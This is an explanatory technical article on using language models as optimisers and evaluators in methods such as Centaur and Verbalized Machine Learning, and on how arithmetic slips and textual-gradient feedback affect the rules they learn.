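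A conventional optimiser can give a language model's search better direction. Ferreira and colleagues combined CMA-ES with a language model in a method called Centaur. On 30% of the tries, the model received CMA-ES's proposal and its current estimate of where good settings lie, and could replace the proposal with its own. In one case it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739, the best average in the study (lower is better). With Qwen3.5-27B it reached 0.9763, but when Qwen made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902, much worse than the 0.9785 that CMA-ES achieved alone.

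## When the model also evaluates the function

A language model can also do the external scorer's work. It writes down a rule, works out what the rule predicts, compares the predictions with the data and rewrites the rule. But if the model makes a mistake applying a correct rule, it may change the rule to fix an error the rule didn't cause.

### How verbalized machine learning works

Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) built such a loop in *Verbalized Machine Learning* (VML). In ordinary machine learning, a line's parameters are two numbers, but in VML they are a passage of text, such as "y = 3x + 4" and any words around it. Training rewrites this text and doesn't change the language model's weights. An update can even turn the line into a curve, which adjusting two numbers can't do.

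At each step, the language model plays two roles. As the learner, it receives the description and one input, writes out its working and predicts the output to two decimal places. The software repeats this for ten examples. As the optimiser, the model then receives the description, the ten inputs with their predictions and correct outputs, and a record of the previous step. It explains what seems wrong and writes a new description, which replaces the old one even if it is worse. The regressions used 100 examples and went through them twice, in 20 steps.

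The software also logged the mean squared error (the squared error averaged over the examples) for the researchers, but didn't use it in training. In one test, Xiao and colleagues did give the optimiser this number, but the results didn't improve and may have got slightly worse. They suggest that a single number contains too little information because it doesn't show which predictions were wrong.

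### From a guess to a line to a curve

The main regressions used Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, without an interpreter. The first description specified only that the task was to predict one real number from another.

In the first task, the data followed y = 3x + 4 plus noise, with inputs between 0 and 2. The learner began by guessing, often repeating the input, and its error on the first batch was 36.3. The optimiser then proposed y = 5.5x + 2.5 and afterwards changed only the numbers. At step 20 the rule was y = 3.27x + 3.54, with an error of 0.09. This is a good fit, but the true line has an error of only about 0.01 on the batches in the published log.

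The second task used y = 3x² + x + 2 plus noise, with inputs between −3 and 1. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote that outputs tended to rise with inputs and proposed y = 2.5x + 1.5, although the largest output in the batch, 17.8, came from the smallest input, −2.4. Proposing a line was a method error, and the mean squared error rose from about 63 to 258. The optimiser then switched to a quadratic, 2.2x² + 1.8x + 0.6. Three steps after it proposed the line, its rule was 3.2x² + 0.8x + 0.6 and the error was 2.4.

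On test data, VML had an error of 0.12 for the line and 2.38 for the polynomial. With in-context regression, where the same model predicted each output from all 100 examples, the best of five runs had errors of 0.38 and 62.96. The large gap on the polynomial may be partly due to test inputs outside the training range, where a written quadratic still applies but there are no nearby examples to interpolate between. The test seems to have included such inputs, because one run with another model fitted the training data well but failed outside its range and had a test error of 356.8.

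### Differences between runs

Xiao and colleagues also ran the polynomial task five times with each of four other models. The table shows the test errors.

| Model | Best run | Median | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 3.8 | 643.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 6.5 | 416.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 356.8 |

In Qwen's worst run, the optimiser chose a straight line at the first step and spent the other 19 steps adjusting it. Better arithmetic alone wouldn't have helped, because no line fits these data well. In DeepSeek's worst run, the optimiser had a nearly correct quadratic after one step, but later updates replaced it with a more complicated function.

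*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) repeated the straight-line task 15 times with Llama-3 70B and the original prompts. The errors ranged from 1.08 to 48.30, so even the best run had a much larger error than the original 0.12. The test data may have differed, but the original figure probably came from an unusually good run.

### How a slip changes a correct rule

Suppose the description already contains the true rule, y = 3x + 4. For an input of 1.7, the prediction should be 5.1 + 4 = 9.1, but the learner writes 8.1. The optimiser receives the rule, the input, the prediction and the correct output, but not the learner's working, so the rule seems to predict 1 too little.

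Raising the slope by 1/1.7, or about 0.59, would close the gap. The rule becomes y = 3.59x + 4, which gives 10.1 at 1.7 when the learner calculates correctly. The learner's execution error has led to a wrong rule, so later predictions will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. The optimiser could prevent this by working out 3 × 1.7 + 4 itself, but it is prompted to improve the description, not to check the predictions.

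One slip in a batch of ten usually does less damage. If the other nine predictions are exactly right, the average gap is only 0.1. An optimiser that adds this to the intercept gets y = 3x + 4.1, and the next batch will show that the rule is slightly too high. Repeated slips in the same direction are worse, because later batches contain the same misleading evidence.

The published logs contain slips. At step 3 of the polynomial run, the rule gives 5.12 for an input of −1.9, but the learner wrote −2.42. The correct output was 11.7, so this slip accounts for about a third of the batch's error of 44.3. It probably did little harm, because the rule was also too low for almost every other input, and the optimiser was right to raise the coefficient of x². Of the 50 predictions printed in the log for quadratic rules, five differ by more than 0.5 from the value the rule gives.

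A calculation slip can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. At step 5 of the straight-line run, the rule gives 12.49 for an input of 1.54, but the learner wrote 11.42, which is closer to the correct output of 8.55.

### Errors in reading the predictions

The optimiser makes arithmetic errors of its own. In the straight-line run, it often stated the average gap between the correct outputs and the predictions, then added it to the intercept. All six averages in the published log are wrong:

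| Step | Average the optimiser stated | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.45 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.23 | −0.63 |
| 5 | −1.44 | −2.48 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

At step 4 the optimiser even changed the slope in the wrong direction. The learner had applied the rule almost perfectly, and its predictions were too low for small inputs and too high for large ones, so the slope was too steep. But the optimiser wrote that the predictions were "generally smaller than the target outputs" and raised both the slope and the intercept. The error rose from 2.6 to 8.1 on the next batch.

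The run still ended near the true line because most of the averages had the right sign and each new batch gave the optimiser another chance to correct the rule. The loop can therefore work on an easy problem despite a lot of bad arithmetic, though it takes extra steps and the result is inexact.

### A correct formula with wrong values

Xiao and colleagues also tested evaluation separately. They gave each model a formula and asked ten times for its value at each of many inputs. Llama-3 70B was accurate on average for a line and a polynomial, and its answers varied little except at one or two inputs. For sin(x), its errors were small only between about −2 and 2, while GPT-4o's were small between about −2.5 and 5. Describing the sine function in words instead of symbols made both models more accurate.

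A model can be much better at giving a formula than at evaluating it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked models to combine several simple calculations, first with letters as inputs and then with numbers. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of the single calculations right. When asked directly for the final result, it gave a correct formula for 83.8% of the lettered problems but a correct number for only 27.5% of the numerical ones. Its accuracy on the numerical problems rose to 84.6% when it broke them into steps itself, and Qwen3-8B reached 98.7% the same way.

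In VML the learner writes out its working, so the low score for direct answers doesn't apply. But each training step in a regression needs ten evaluations, and even if only 1.3% of evaluations were wrong, about one in eight batches would contain at least one error.

### Evaluating the formula in code

Code removes the error in the earlier example. If the learner runs `print(3 * 1.7 + 4)`, the interpreter returns 9.1, so the gap is zero and the optimiser does not change the slope. When code evaluates the function, any gap comes from the rule or from noise in the data.

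Xiao and colleagues tried this on data from y = sin(x) + 2, with a hint in the description that the function was periodic. The training inputs were between −3 and 3, and the test also covered inputs from −6 to 6.

| Test inputs | Llama-3 70B, no code | Llama-3 70B, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | 0.74 | 0.00001 |
| Outside the training range | 11.17 | 0.00001 |
| Overall | 5.96 | 0.00001 |

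The remaining error is about what rounding to two decimal places would cause.

Wrong sine values can't easily explain the whole difference. Sines lie between −1 and 1, so mistaking one for another adds at most 4 to the squared error. An average of 11.17 means that the rule learned without code was also wrong, or that the learner gave values that no sine can have. We would expect a wrong rule if the optimiser had learned from bad predictions, but the researchers don't report a test that separates the two causes. They could do so by using Python to evaluate the rule learned without code.

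An earlier study of rule-finding, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), also found that language models were good at proposing rules when an interpreter applied them, but had trouble applying their own rules. Even with an interpreter, though, the model has to choose the type of rule. Without the hint about periodicity, GPT-4o chose a straight line for the sine data.

### Instructions to check calculations

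The optimiser can also identify a calculation error correctly. In another test, Xiao and colleagues made 100 training problems and 100 test problems by changing the numbers in a school word problem. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved about 80% of the test problems. VML then rewrote the model's instructions over ten steps, and average accuracy over five runs rose to 98%.

In the run the paper describes in detail, the first rewrite set out the correct reasoning, and accuracy reached about 91%. At step 3, the optimiser wrote that most of the remaining errors came from inaccurate calculation and told the learner to verify its work, and accuracy rose to 96%. At step 6, the optimiser broke the instructions into smaller steps that were easier to check.

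More than half of the gain therefore came before any instruction to check. The later rewrites also made the instructions more detailed, so checking may not account for all of the remaining gain. Every problem had the same structure, which let the optimiser write instructions for that one calculation. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that a general prompt to check answers didn't stop errors from building up in their running-total test.

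### Written criticism as a gradient

VML belongs to a wider group of methods that improve prompts through written criticism, which researchers call a textual gradient. Where gradient descent uses numbers, a textual gradient is a passage that explains what is wrong with an output and how to fix it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to work by Pryzant and colleagues in 2023 and writes the update as

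pₜ₊₁ = pₜ ⊕ g(pₜ)

where pₜ is the current prompt, g(pₜ) is the criticism and ⊕ means that a language model rewrites the prompt to follow it.

*TextGrad* (2024) extends this to chains of model calls. It works backwards from the final output, using the criticism of later calls to identify what should change at each call. *NLPG* (2026) does the same for systems of several modules, and sends each module's criticism only to the modules that supplied its input.

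In the earlier example, the squared error is (prediction − 9.1)², and its derivative with respect to the slope is 2 × (prediction − 9.1) × 1.7. For the correct prediction of 9.1, the derivative is 0, so gradient descent would not change the slope. For the learner's mistaken prediction of 8.1, it is −3.4, so gradient descent would raise the slope. A numerical gradient would therefore be wrong too if it used that mistaken prediction, but ordinary software computes the prediction exactly. Unlike a gradient, written criticism can also be vague about the size of the change. *Feedback Descent* (2025) acknowledges that such feedback is approximate and sometimes contradictory, and that it lacks gradient descent's guarantees of convergence.

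Xiao and colleagues tried a version of VML that split the optimiser's work into separate calls for the error, the criticism and the rewrite. It did slightly worse than a single call at fitting the straight line, perhaps because information got lost between calls.

### Does the criticism respond to real errors?

Two studies suggest that prompt improvement by language models often doesn't depend on accurate feedback. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) invented mistakes by flipping another model's answers, then gave them to GPT-4 to criticise. On three of four tasks, the resulting prompts worked about as well as prompts based on real mistakes. They worked slightly worse on the fourth, which was counting objects.

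In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the correct answers instead. For arithmetic problems, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each answer before Claude 3.7 Sonnet criticised its own work. Using wrong answers for the criticism caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three sets of problems, though the tests could have missed small effects. A method that followed a gradient should have learned the wrong answers, or at least done worse. Melcer and colleagues think the criticism mostly produces general advice, such as writing out the steps, which helps even when the particular complaint is wrong.

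In one logic puzzle, it was impossible to tell whether one character was lying, but a model acting as critic treated the puzzle as having a definite answer. The optimiser then produced an instruction never to settle for "unknown" too early. The instruction was bad logic, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer in that test.

These results are less reassuring for regression. General advice can improve a prompt even if the mistake it addresses was invented, but a slope of 3.59 is wrong when the true slope is 3.

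Newer methods are meant to locate errors more precisely. *TextResNet* (2026) separates the faults each step in a chain introduces from those carried over from earlier steps. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) sorts errors into bad wording, bad strategies and the wrong choice of strategy. It has no category for a good strategy carried out wrongly, so it would have to misclassify the learner's 8.1 or leave it unclassified.

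Showing the optimiser the working helps. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), the optimiser reads the reasoning from several failed runs and identifies where each first went wrong, so it could catch an error like 5.1 + 4 = 8.1. Checks from outside the model are another option. In *Harness as an Asset* (2026), a failed Python check determines what is wrong and in which direction to change it, and the language model estimates only the size of the change. Ben Amor and colleagues had a model adjust a table-tennis robot after analysing how each setting affected where the ball landed. Their loop measured the landing position, so the model didn't have to calculate the result of its own proposal.

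### Rejecting bad updates

Zhang and colleagues tried to make VML more reliable by letting it reject new descriptions. The method keeps ten descriptions and averages their predictions. The learner applies each proposed description to the same batch as the old one, and a program computes the total squared error of each. If the new description's error is no larger, it replaces the old one. If its error is larger by d, the program accepts it with probability e^(−d/2).

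This reduced the average error on the straight line from 8.68 for a single VML run to 1.00, and on the polynomial from 74.77 to 9.02. A second version, which gives better descriptions more weight, reduced the polynomial error to 3.10. Keeping ten descriptions doesn't fully explain the gain, since in a separate test on the line, the error was 0.88 with rejection and 2.09 when the program accepted every proposal. The method took about 15 times as long as a single run.

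The program scores the learner's predictions, so it can still reject a correct rule if the learner slips when applying it. Suppose the old and new descriptions would both predict a batch perfectly, but the learner misses by 1 when it applies the new one. The program then accepts the new description only 61% of the time. If the miss is 7.5, about the size of the slip at −1.9, the program almost certainly rejects the new description. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits VML's arithmetic errors, and they recommend it more for classification and finding rules than for precise numerical prediction.

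### Stronger models

The problem also seems smaller in stronger models, though the evidence is indirect. On the straight line, all five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs had errors of 0.027 or less, compared with 0.12 for Llama-3 70B. But Sonnet also had the worst polynomial run in the table, so doing better on an easy function didn't make it reliable on a harder one. Xiao and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 learned the line faster, but they compared only the best five of ten runs for each size.

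These models are all from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues still used Llama-3 70B in 2026. GPT-5.5 can multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, so it would probably apply a rule like y = 3x + 4 correctly almost every time. But an optimiser could still choose a straight line for curved data.
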